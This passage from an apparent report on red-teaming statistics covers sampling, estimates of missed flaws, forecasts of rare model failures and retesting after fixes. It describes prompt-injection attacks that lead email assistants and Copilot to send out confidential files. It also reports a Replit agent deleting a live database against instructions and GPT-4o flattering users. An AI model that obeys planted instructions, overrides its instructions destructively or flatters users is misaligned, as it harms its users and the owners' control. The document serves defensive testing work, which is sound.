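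The number of flaws in the control also matters. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models files with known numbers of flaws. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in C files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. If an owner plants a single flaw in a clean system, the tester's success rate may be much higher than on a real system with many flaws.

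A positive control is therefore evidence only about weaknesses similar to the one it contains, and someone has to think of a weakness before building a control for it. The architects' copy without the approval step can't show whether the testers would have noticed a different weakness, such as an attacker being able to get files out through the assistant's calendar invitations.

### Random tries and a search for the worst case

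An attack success rate of 0.1% can describe two very different assistants. Against one, every email works one time in a thousand, while against the other, one email in a thousand always works and the rest never do. A test that sends 300 random emails once each has a 74% chance of finding nothing in either case. But against the second assistant, an attacker who finds an email that works can steal a file with every message until somebody stops them.

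Repeating each email would distinguish the two cases. If the testers sent every email a hundred times, about 10% would succeed at least once against the first assistant, compared with 0.1% against the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) similarly uses a few tries at each request to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, and then predicts what share would succeed if an attacker made many more tries.

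Attackers also look for an email that works rather than picking one at random from the tester's pool, and they may look outside the pool. If every attack in one set fails, that puts no limit on the success rate of a different set, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. If the 300 emails were in English, the partners have learned little about attacks in Portuguese, which produced two of the supplier's three successes.

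Kaur compared two AI benchmarks with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. The prompts within a benchmark were about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Some of this difference is appropriate, since most people are not attackers. Developers need a collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, but Kaur knows of no large public one.

A deliberate search comes closer to what an attacker does. The clearest example is Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which broke defences that had stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list. But a search that finds nothing gives no success rate, because the rule of three doesn't apply when someone picks the tries that seem most likely to work. The owner has to rely on the searcher's skill, which a positive control helps to check. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues,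 2025) adds that a search can also alarm people unnecessarily, by finding an input so strange that no user would ever send it. Most systems face both accidents among ordinary users and determined attackers. Random tries suit questions about the first, and searches suit questions about the second.

### What two teams missed

If two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it was equally good at finding the others, its 15 findings are a quarter of the total, so there are 60 in all. Together the teams have found 30 different weaknesses, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

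The estimate is the product of the two teams' totals divided by the number both teams found: 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next.

With only five shared findings, the estimate is very rough. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, lowers it from 60 to 55. The usual 95% interval around 55 extends up to about 83, and its lower end is below 30, the number of weaknesses the teams have already found. The estimate also depends on correctly judging whether two reports describe the same weakness. The uncorrected estimate would be 75 if the teams really shared four findings and 50 if they shared six.

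A more serious problem is that some weaknesses are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy weaknesses, of which each team finds half, and 100 hard ones, of which each team finds a tenth. Each team will report about 20 weaknesses, and the two reports will have about five easy ones and one hard one in common. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 6, or about 67, when the true number is 120. The easy weaknesses create most of the overlap and make the teams look more thorough than they are. Another thousand weaknesses that neither team could find would not change the estimate.

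The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in networks and the other in deceiving employees, few of their findings will overlap, even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. But two teams of security professionals have often learned the same methods and used the same tools, so an estimate that is too low is more likely.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a related problem, counting an AI agent's unlogged actions, where the true count was known. In the main experiment, the estimated range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of faults. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the result to just under the 90% target.

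The method's failures are more relevant to red teams. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the remaining record could not capture either, which resembles a weakness that is hard for both teams to find. With a fifth more losses of this kind, the range contained the true count only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. Nothing in the output indicated that the estimate was wrong. Matching records by what the action did, without an exact identifier, also caused failures. Red teams would have a similar problem if two reports described the same flaw in different words.

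Owners should therefore treat a large estimate as a warning and a small one as weak reassurance. If two teams share only 5 findings out of 30, they have missed many weaknesses, unless they were looking in different places. If both teams find the same 20 weaknesses, the estimate of remaining weaknesses is zero, but both may have missed the same ones.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers of language models can also ask a model the same question thousands of times. A request that the model usually refuses may get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet happened in testing.

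They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each of, say, 1,000 requests, and look at the riskiest. The highest probability in a set tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. Suppose it is 1 in 10⁴ among 100 requests and 1 in 10³ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the riskiest one in the test. The real method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities instead of using two points.

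Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline method.

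A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. But such a forecast can be much better than assuming there will be no failures because the test found none. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted answers with a telltale keyword, and its forecasts of whether the highest risk would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

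The forecasts assume that the requests after release will be like those in the test, only more numerous. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or users who start using it in new ways. Their largest forecasts covered sets of requests about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of requests a day.

The main practical difficulty is that estimating very small probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from a copy of the model whose internal activity they have changed so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the change. If the copy is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With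 this method they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Kaur's limit on what a test of feasible size can establish assumes that testers sample from the unaltered model, so this method weakens the limit, at least for a developer asking about particular requests.

They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk. They had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A developer could test the original wording a million times, see no failures, and release a model that fails more than a quarter of the time on that paraphrase.

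Angell and colleagues also show how much a single try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when they took one answer to each, and to 74% when they took 10,000. The second figure may be too high, because an AI judge marked the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one failure in 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model when given 10,000 answers to each. The judge belongs to the same family as the one whose verdicts people mostly rejected in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, though many of the replies in that paper came from deliberate attacks. Somebody would have to read the flagged answers to find out how much of the 74% is real.

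The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually doesn't. The experiments tested small models that answered single questions without a reasoning stage. An assistant that reads email, searches folders and sends files has many more ways to fail, and nobody has yet shown that its rare failures follow such a regular pattern.

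## Getting weaknesses fixed and testing again

The architects' testers have shown that a criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox can steal confidential plans. The person who has to repair the assistant probably didn't see the attack, so the testers must explain in their report how to repeat it, why it worked and who is responsible for the repair.

### What a usable finding contains

A finding that reads "assistant vulnerable to malicious emails, high risk" would be of little use to the IT staff, because they couldn't tell which emails cause the problem or check later whether they had solved it. The testers write this instead.

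| Part of the finding | What the testers write |
|---|---|
| Steps | From the test supplier's account, reply to an existing conversation with the saved Portuguese message. It worked on the twelfth try. |
| Conditions | The assistant's version and the date. The supplier is in the address book, and the assistant sends files to anyone there without approval. |
| Consequence | A marked plan reached the supplier's mailbox. A criminal could get other clients' plans the same way. |
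| Cause | The assistant obeyed an instruction in an incoming email, and no employee had to approve the file. |
| Owner | The head of IT for the approval rule, and the company that provides the assistant for its obedience to incoming email. |

If the report leaves out the number of tries, an engineer might send the message once, see it fail and close the finding as a mistake. The engineer also needs the consequence to judge how urgent the repair is and the cause to know what to change.

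Naming an owner matters because a report addressed to everybody can easily go unhandled. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to send a report directly to the maintainers of the affected part of the system and copy the security team. It also asks reporters to include any temporary protection they have noticed, so that users can defend themselves until the fix is ready.

### Blocking an attack and removing its cause

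The architects' IT staff first add a filter that rejects the Portuguese message. The testers then send the message 35 times, and it fails every time. They send it that many times because it worked only about one time in twelve before the fix, and 35 attempts give a useless filter less than a 5% chance of seeming to work.

The testers then reword the message and put it in an attachment, and on the fourth try a marked file leaves the firm. The filter blocks only the original message. The assistant still obeys instructions in email and sends files to suppliers without asking.

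The firm now makes the assistant ask for approval before it sends a file to anyone outside. The testers try the original message again, along with new wordings in both languages, attachments and a second supplier's account. They also write attacks aimed at the new rule, such as giving a confidential plan a harmless file name. No file leaves without approval, but the assistant keeps preparing files for the criminal. The firm has blocked the easiest way to get files out, but it can't by itself stop the assistant from obeying the criminal's instructions. An employee who sees fifty approval requests a day may also approve the wrong one by mistake, so the testers hide a few attacks among ordinary requests. Finally, they check that the assistant can still send legitimate files, because an assistant that sends nothing would pass every other test.

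Software patches can fail in the same way as the architects' filter. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. Simpler flaws and newer models might give better results. But an owner who relies on the tests that came with a patch may not notice that the flaw remains. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that benchmark scores often fail to reveal this too.

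Patches can also be incomplete. In 2015 researchers disclosed a group of Android flaws, known as Stagefright, that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that the patch for one of these flaws left many related ones open, and that other people later found several of those independently.

### The airport red team before September 2001

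Some of the weaknesses that testers find are never repaired at all. In the Pentagon's weapons programmes, testers came back to find 19 of 20 known weaknesses uncorrected. The US aviation agency, the FAA, had a similar problem with the findings of a red team it set up in 1990 after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103.

The team had four to eight agents, who travelled to airports and secretly tried to get past security. The FAA's local staff also ran tests, but their rules were designed to be fair to the airlines, so they put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might.

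After the attacks of 11 September 2001, team member Bogdan Dzakovic alleged that FAA managers had deliberately suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, sent the results to the president.

The inspector general found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. FAA security headquarters received the reports but did not track whether anybody corrected the weaknesses. It sent letters of correction to airlines but did not routinely share them with the red team or the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The FAA also issued fines, but screening showed no lasting improvement. The Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public.

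The investigators did not find a deliberate cover-up. Their conclusions on Dzakovic's specific allegations were mixed.

| Allegation | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|
| Managers told the team not to return to airports that had done badly | They could not confirm it. Retesting was not part of the team's assigned role. |
| A manager ordered the team to warn local FAA staff before tests | True for tests of explosive-detection machines. The manager said that agents kept arriving to find machines out of service. The failure rate rose slightly after the order. |
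| A manager had him leave an airline employee's damaging remark out of a report | They could not confirm it. The manager denied it, and a colleague did not remember the remark. |
| An official had him exclude data that made screening software look bad | Witnesses disagreed. The study had other irregularities. |

An allegation may still be true even if investigators could not confirm it. One potential witness withdrew, citing fear of retaliation, and Dzakovic called the investigation superficial.

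In a 1996 test at Frankfurt, a red team planned to send 60 fake bombs through the screening of checked baggage. Screeners missed the first 13, so the FAA paused the test to let the airlines improve. A few months later, screeners missed the next 18, and the FAA ended the test. By the rule of three, 31 misses in 31 tries put the detection rate for such bags below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

Dzakovic cited the Frankfurt test as a failure that nobody followed up. The inspector general replied that the FAA had expected poor results and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. Officials had also used X-ray images from the test to train screeners, and Germany had agreed to add layers of security, but nobody had told the red team any of this.

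The government created this team after one disaster and overhauled airport security after another. In the decade between, failed tests had little lasting effect. Repairs are easy to put off after a failed test, because nobody has died and the work costs money now. The lack of a recent disaster can't be the whole explanation, though, because a local office can't act on findings it never receives. It is also unclear whether acting on the findings would have prevented the attacks of 2001, since many of the tests involved bombs in baggage and the hijackers used the aircraft themselves as weapons.

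The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security, promised to track each recommendation, follow up on late responses and compare every airport's results over time. Dzakovic conceded that the agency was passing on results well, but thought its tests had become audits that no longer imitated an adversary.

### The covert tests of 2015

In 2015 undercover investigators tried to carry fake bombs and weapons through TSA checkpoints. ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one, an investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

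The figure came from officials briefed on the results, which the Department of Homeland Security kept secret. The department's inspector general, John Roth, gave a less detailed account in public. The Washington Times (2015) reports that the tests took place at eight airports, and that investigators blamed the equipment, the screeners' mistakes and the agency's rules. Roth said some layers of security were "simply missing".

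The investigators were deliberately looking for ways past the screeners, so a failure rate of 96% in these tests doesn't mean that 96% of real weapons get through. The department made a similar point in a statement quoted by International Business Times, saying that such numbers "never look good out of context". This context does less to explain the screeners' failure with the man who had already set off an alarm.

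The official response was much faster than the FAA's. Roth (2015) told a congressional committee that within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results, the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, had summoned the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the problems. Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Tightens Airport Security After Screeners Fail Undercover Tests* lists the measures Johnson announced, including revised procedures, training for every screening officer and supervisor, equipment tests and more covert testing. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that he also reassigned the TSA's acting head after the story broke. Warnings can therefore bring quick action without a new disaster, at least when the last disaster is as well remembered as September 2001.

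But quick action doesn't prove that the weaknesses were fixed. Roth's office had tested the previous generation of body scanners in 2011, more broadly than in 2015, and had found significant weaknesses then too. The new machines had not solved the problem. It is harder to say whether they had reduced it, because the tests differed and the detailed results are secret. Repeating some of the 2011 tests unchanged on the new machines would have allowed a direct comparison.

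### Does fixing flaws lower the risk?

Repairs cost money, and in 2005 the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching software flaws has little long-term benefit. Whether he was right depends on how many flaws remain and whether attackers would have found the ones that defenders fix.

Suppose a program has 60 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its owner fixes 50. An attacker who has found three of the 60 at random has a 57% chance of losing all three. If the program has 1,000 flaws, fixing 50 would remove all three only about once in 8,500 cases. But some flaws are easier to find than others. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same 50, fixing those is very useful even though 950 remain.

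Two studies in 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. One came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and its lead author, Ablon, presented the results in the slides *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Herr, Schneier and Morris wrote the other.

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 from a private group that built attacks, 2002–2016 | More than 2,600 reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, mostly serious |
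| What counted as rediscovery | Somebody else found the flaw and made it public | A second party reported the flaw independently, normally before a public fix |
| Rate | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over the full 14 years | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android (OpenSSL, with only 57 flaws, was lower) |

The rates differ partly because the two studies examined different kinds of flaws. Ablon treats the private group as a stand-in for a government's hackers, and such a group has reason to keep flaws that other people are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied only reported flaws in popular products, which many people search with similar tools, so their collection probably contains more flaws that are easy to find.

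Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND counted a flaw as undiscovered if another government had found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could rarely see duplicates after a fix came out, because people then have little reason to report the flaw, so they think their rate is too low. But some of their duplicates may not be independent, since news of one flaw draws other researchers to the same code.

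Even counting duplicates was difficult. The first version of the paper, in July 2017, gave a rate of 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers soon acknowledged mistakes. Some of the duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They checked the Chrome duplicates by hand before publishing the lower figures in October.

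RAND's 5.7% is probably the better guide to flaws that an intelligence agency has chosen to keep, and 12.7% to browser flaws that bounty hunters report. Neither study measured how often criminals find what defenders have found. Ablon points out that a low rate could mean either that flaws are so numerous that fixing one gives little protection, or that they are so hard to find that nobody else is likely to find this one. Either would be an argument for a government to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. The argument against is that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too dangerous. A network owner whose red team has found a way in has an easier choice, because leaving the weakness there saves only the cost of the repair.

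### Do AI tools find the same flaws?

The studies from 2017 predate AI systems that search for flaws, and the new evidence at first looks contradictory. According to the current Linux kernel documentation, several researchers regularly report the same AI-found flaws to the security team at once, often on the same day. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said duplicate reports were reaching the kernel's security list daily, which had never happened before.

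Controlled comparisons show much less overlap. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran three models on the same code. Of the 121 possible flaws they found, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models looked for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. The best model found its target in 5 of 18 attempts, and the worst in none.

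Models do better with repeated tries and some help. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that their company's AI system had already found. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 84. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which removes much of the work of searching a large program.

These results are compatible. If one scan has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, two independent scans will both find it only once in 400 times. But if a hundred other people scan the same code, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will find it. Many people search Linux for flaws, so rediscovery there is probably much more common now than in 2017. A program that only one company uses may get no outside scans.

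AI tools have also provided evidence about how many faults remain. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed over 18 months, and asked AI agents to find them in the older code. The best agent found only 21%. Most of the other bugs the agents reported were also real, and the researchers estimate that, at their current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. Many of these bugs are unrelated to security, but the result fits Rescorla's picture of a stock of faults too large to exhaust.

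The same study also gives a reason to fix them. Among bugs of the same type, those found by separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. If attackers use similar tools, an owner who runs those tools first and repairs what they find will remove many of the flaws that attackers are most likely to find. People still need to search in other ways. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents all missed the same 23 flaws, many more than would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

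### Publishing or withholding

Researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's software have usually reported it privately, waited for a fix and then published their findings. Keeping the flaw secret at first gives the maintainers time to fix it before attackers learn of it. Publishing it lets users see why they should install the fix, and puts pressure on an owner who would prefer to do nothing.

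Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that this secrecy is now worth much less because attackers can find the same flaws by running the same models. Maintainers' main difficulty is now working out which reports are real.

The Linux project has partly adopted this view. It tells people in its documentation to treat any flaw found with AI as public, but to withhold the code that demonstrates the attack and just mention that they have it. Serious flaws that attackers can easily exploit still go to the private security list. This is a reasonable compromise, although a capable model may soon be able to rebuild the attack from a description alone.

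The case for openness is weaker when outsiders can't easily find the weakness themselves. A stranger can't scan the architects' assistant as they could scan Linux, so publishing the Portuguese message before the repair would mostly help thieves. The firm should still send it privately to the assistant's provider, whose other customers may have the same weakness. Airport authorities could publish how often screeners failed without explaining how the investigators got past them. But they have to give those details to the people responsible for the repair, which the FAA often failed to do.

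### When a changed system needs a new test

A test result applies only to the system as it was when it was tested. The architects therefore save every attack that worked and run the whole set again after each update. This takes little effort and catches old weaknesses that return, but it repeats known attacks, so it does little to reveal new weaknesses.

They therefore plan a new adaptive test whenever the assistant gains a power, such as making payments, or loses a protection, such as the approval rule. A change outside the firm can also justify a new test. If criminals start using a much better AI model to write their emails, last year's failed attacks become weaker evidence that the assistant is secure, even if the assistant has not changed.

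A fixed timetable, such as the three years between tests at European banks, is a useful minimum, but a model can change between scheduled tests. The architects' provider updated the model in the middle of a four-week test. The update stopped one of the successful attacks, and nobody at the firm knows why. The testers keep that attack in the saved set because the next update could make it work again.

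## What red teams and incident records each miss

Red teams can find weaknesses that no attacker has used, but they may not think of some failures that incident records include. Comparing their findings with incident records is difficult because red teams usually report in private, while incident databases rely on public information. The Agent Incident Registry, from September 2026, allows a rough comparison for AI agents because it includes both flaws that researchers demonstrated and events that harmed somebody, and Kumar and colleagues recorded which was which.

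### 487 cases involving AI agents

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and news reports, and found 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. After merging 115 duplicate accounts of the same events, they had 487 records. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it showing what had happened. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

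An incident record that counts only harm to real people or organisations will miss weaknesses that researchers demonstrate safely. It would include the case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. But if a researcher used a test account to prove that an agent could leak data, the record would leave that out because no one was harmed.

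| How the case became public | Records | Records with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations, 5 involved harm. In one of the five, a demonstration ran code on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. Of the 202 records of attacks and failures outside tests, 179 involved harm.

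One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all of them. The second person could see the first person's decisions, so the check would catch slips but doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree. The researchers disclose that they have a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for AI agents.

### Why the shares are not failure rates

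Harm occurred in 89% of the attacks and failures outside tests, but in only 2% of the disclosures and demonstrations. These figures do not show that nine in ten agent failures hurt somebody, or that criminals almost never use the flaws that researchers find.

The 89% is high partly because harmless failures seldom become public. If the architects' assistant prepares the wrong file and an employee cancels it, no journalist will hear about it. The 2% is low mainly because researchers try not to hurt anyone. It also leaves out later harm, because when criminals exploit a flaw that a researcher has already disclosed, their attack gets its own record if a separate source documents the harm.

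Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the times the agent worked safely. Suppose people give an agent a million tasks in a year and it does harm in 100 of them, a failure rate of 0.01%. Ten of those cases become public, and researchers demonstrate 30 flaws. A registry of these 40 cases would show harm in 25% of them. If the researchers demonstrated 60 flaws the next year and everything else stayed the same, the share would fall to 14%, even though the agent was no safer.

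In the real registry, the share of records involving harm also depends on which sources are included. A generative AI agent itself took the damaging action, or could have, in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm. One independent research website was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved harm. Without that website the share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%.

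The registry could also mislead somebody deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Among these 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, which act only when a user asks, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Autonomous agents may well be more dangerous, but this almost sevenfold difference mostly reflects how people found out about each kind of system. Attacks and failures outside tests account for 7 of the 83 assistant records (8%) and 33 of the 59 records about autonomous agents (56%), almost the same as the shares with harm.

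The 115 duplicates also cannot show how many cases are missing in the way that the overlap between two red teams' findings might. Kumar and colleagues note that their sources overlap and that they did not choose them at random. News sites often repeat each other, so a widely reported case appears several times, while a failure that nobody disclosed cannot appear.

### What a suite of attacks leaves out

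The registry can show which kinds of failure a test leaves out, though not how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a published suite of 1,054 test cases. In each case, an agent uses a tool to fetch text that contains an attacker's instruction. The suite combines 17 tools with 62 attacks, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

The researchers sorted the tools by the kind of product they most resemble. This was partly a matter of judgement, since the cases don't run inside real products.

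| Kind of product | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 |
| Agents that browse the web | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The nine other attack surfaces in the registry | 0 |

The nine surfaces without any cases include consumer chatbots, agents that operate a whole computer, and groups of agents that work together.

A more serious gap is that every InjecAgent case needs an attacker. The registry has 92 failures without one, and 87 of them did harm. The gap is somewhat smaller for a suite that tests language models, because the registry's totals imply that 44 of the 92 involve physical machines without generative AI. In another 38, a generative agent acted by itself, and 34 of these did harm. Those 34 are still 42% of the 81 cases in which a generative agent's own action did harm.

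InjecAgent tests only planted instructions, by design. A developer whose agent resists all 1,054 attacks has therefore learned nothing about whether it would delete a database by mistake. This is another threat-model coverage gap, and adding more planted instructions would not close it. Testers could instead give the agent ordinary work under awkward conditions, for example by increasing its workload, changing its permissions halfway through a task, or interrupting it to see how it recovers.

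Kumar and colleagues don't recommend matching the number of tests to the number of records. They searched in English, and some kinds of case attract more publicity than others. A developer can get the idea of testing for accidental deletion from the registry, but has to decide how much to test for it based on what the agent can delete.

### A leak with no known victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim told Microsoft that a stranger could steal this information by sending an employee one email. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June.

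*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account. The attack used an email containing instructions that Copilot would follow, and the employee who received it didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot fetched the email along with genuine documents, followed the instructions and sent confidential information to an address the attacker controlled. The researchers had to get past several protections, including a filter meant to catch such emails. They knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

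A search for past victims would not have revealed the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and said nobody had exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency's assessment, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

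The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than the demonstration. The researchers could stop Copilot from mentioning the malicious email in its answer, so an employee would have had little reason to suspect a theft. Microsoft runs the service and may have been able to search its logs for signs of theft, but outsiders have to rely on its account of what it found. The researchers' company sells protection against this kind of attack, so they had an interest in making the flaw sound important, but Microsoft itself repaired the flaw and rated its severity.

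Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call the attack a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product that companies were using. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration because nobody has documented a loss. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the attack should be included in a count of weaknesses but not in a count of victims.

Testers could have got the idea for the attack from earlier demonstrations. Willison (2025), in a blog post about Ravia's article, describes the flaw as an extended variant of attacks that had already worked on a dozen products. A record limited to proven harm would have omitted those demonstrations, which is a good reason for a registry to include them, as long as it labels them clearly.

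Repairing this flaw did not end leaks from Copilot. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw, since repaired, that would have let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. The two may have had different technical causes, so replaying the 2025 attack might not have revealed the second flaw.

### A failure with no attacker

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, encourage their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's tests.

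| Test before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a release, but these mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user. This model misbehaved without anyone attacking it. The company trusted the good scores over its experts' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

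The user trial was a poor check on flattery because people like being flattered. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it looks at the same kind of rating in its trials, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

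OpenAI watched how people used the new version and read their feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company with a few hundred users might have needed months to notice the same problem, because a person who gets praise for a bad business plan is unlikely to complain.

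A red team that imitated only hackers and criminals would probably have missed this failure too. A team like Microsoft's, which also plays ordinary users in distress, would have had a better chance of finding it. It might have presented a reckless plan in several conversations and checked whether the model ever objected. OpenAI reserves red teaming for models that could be its most advanced and for risky new products, so it may not have red teamed this update.

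The experts had noticed a sign of the problem before release, so OpenAI did not depend entirely on users to reveal it. Part of the failure was how the company weighed the evidence. It has since promised to add tests for flattery, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, and to give hands-on testing more weight. Flattery tests will help with the next model that flatters people, but being willing to delay a release because an experienced tester feels uneasy will probably help more with problems that nobody has named yet.

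OpenAI's account is good evidence that the model behaved badly with real users, but it doesn't identify anyone who was harmed or show how much damage the behavior did.

### What red teams do and what intruders do

Red teams also differ from real attackers in ordinary computer security. Expel, a company that monitors its clients' systems for intrusions, compared the two using its own alerts (Shank and Nahorney, 2026, *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*). The article promotes the company's annual report and gives percentages but not the number of incidents.

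| | More common in red team exercises | More common in real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud systems | Getting in, gaining greater permissions, and moving from one machine to another (in exercises only) | Exploring what the account can reach, doing damage, and controlling infected machines remotely (in real attacks only) |
| Individual computers and servers | Stealing passwords, by 17 percentage points | Avoiding detection, by 13 percentage points; arranging to stay in the system and taking data out (both in real attacks only) |

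Red teams caused 32.2% of the incidents that Expel saw in its clients' cloud systems. Cloud systems accounted for 2.5% of all the incidents, so red team exercises in the cloud made up about 0.8% of the total. Shank and Nahorney conclude that red teams pay too much attention to the cloud, but the percentages alone don't establish this, because a rare attack on a company's central database can do more damage than a hundred infected laptops.

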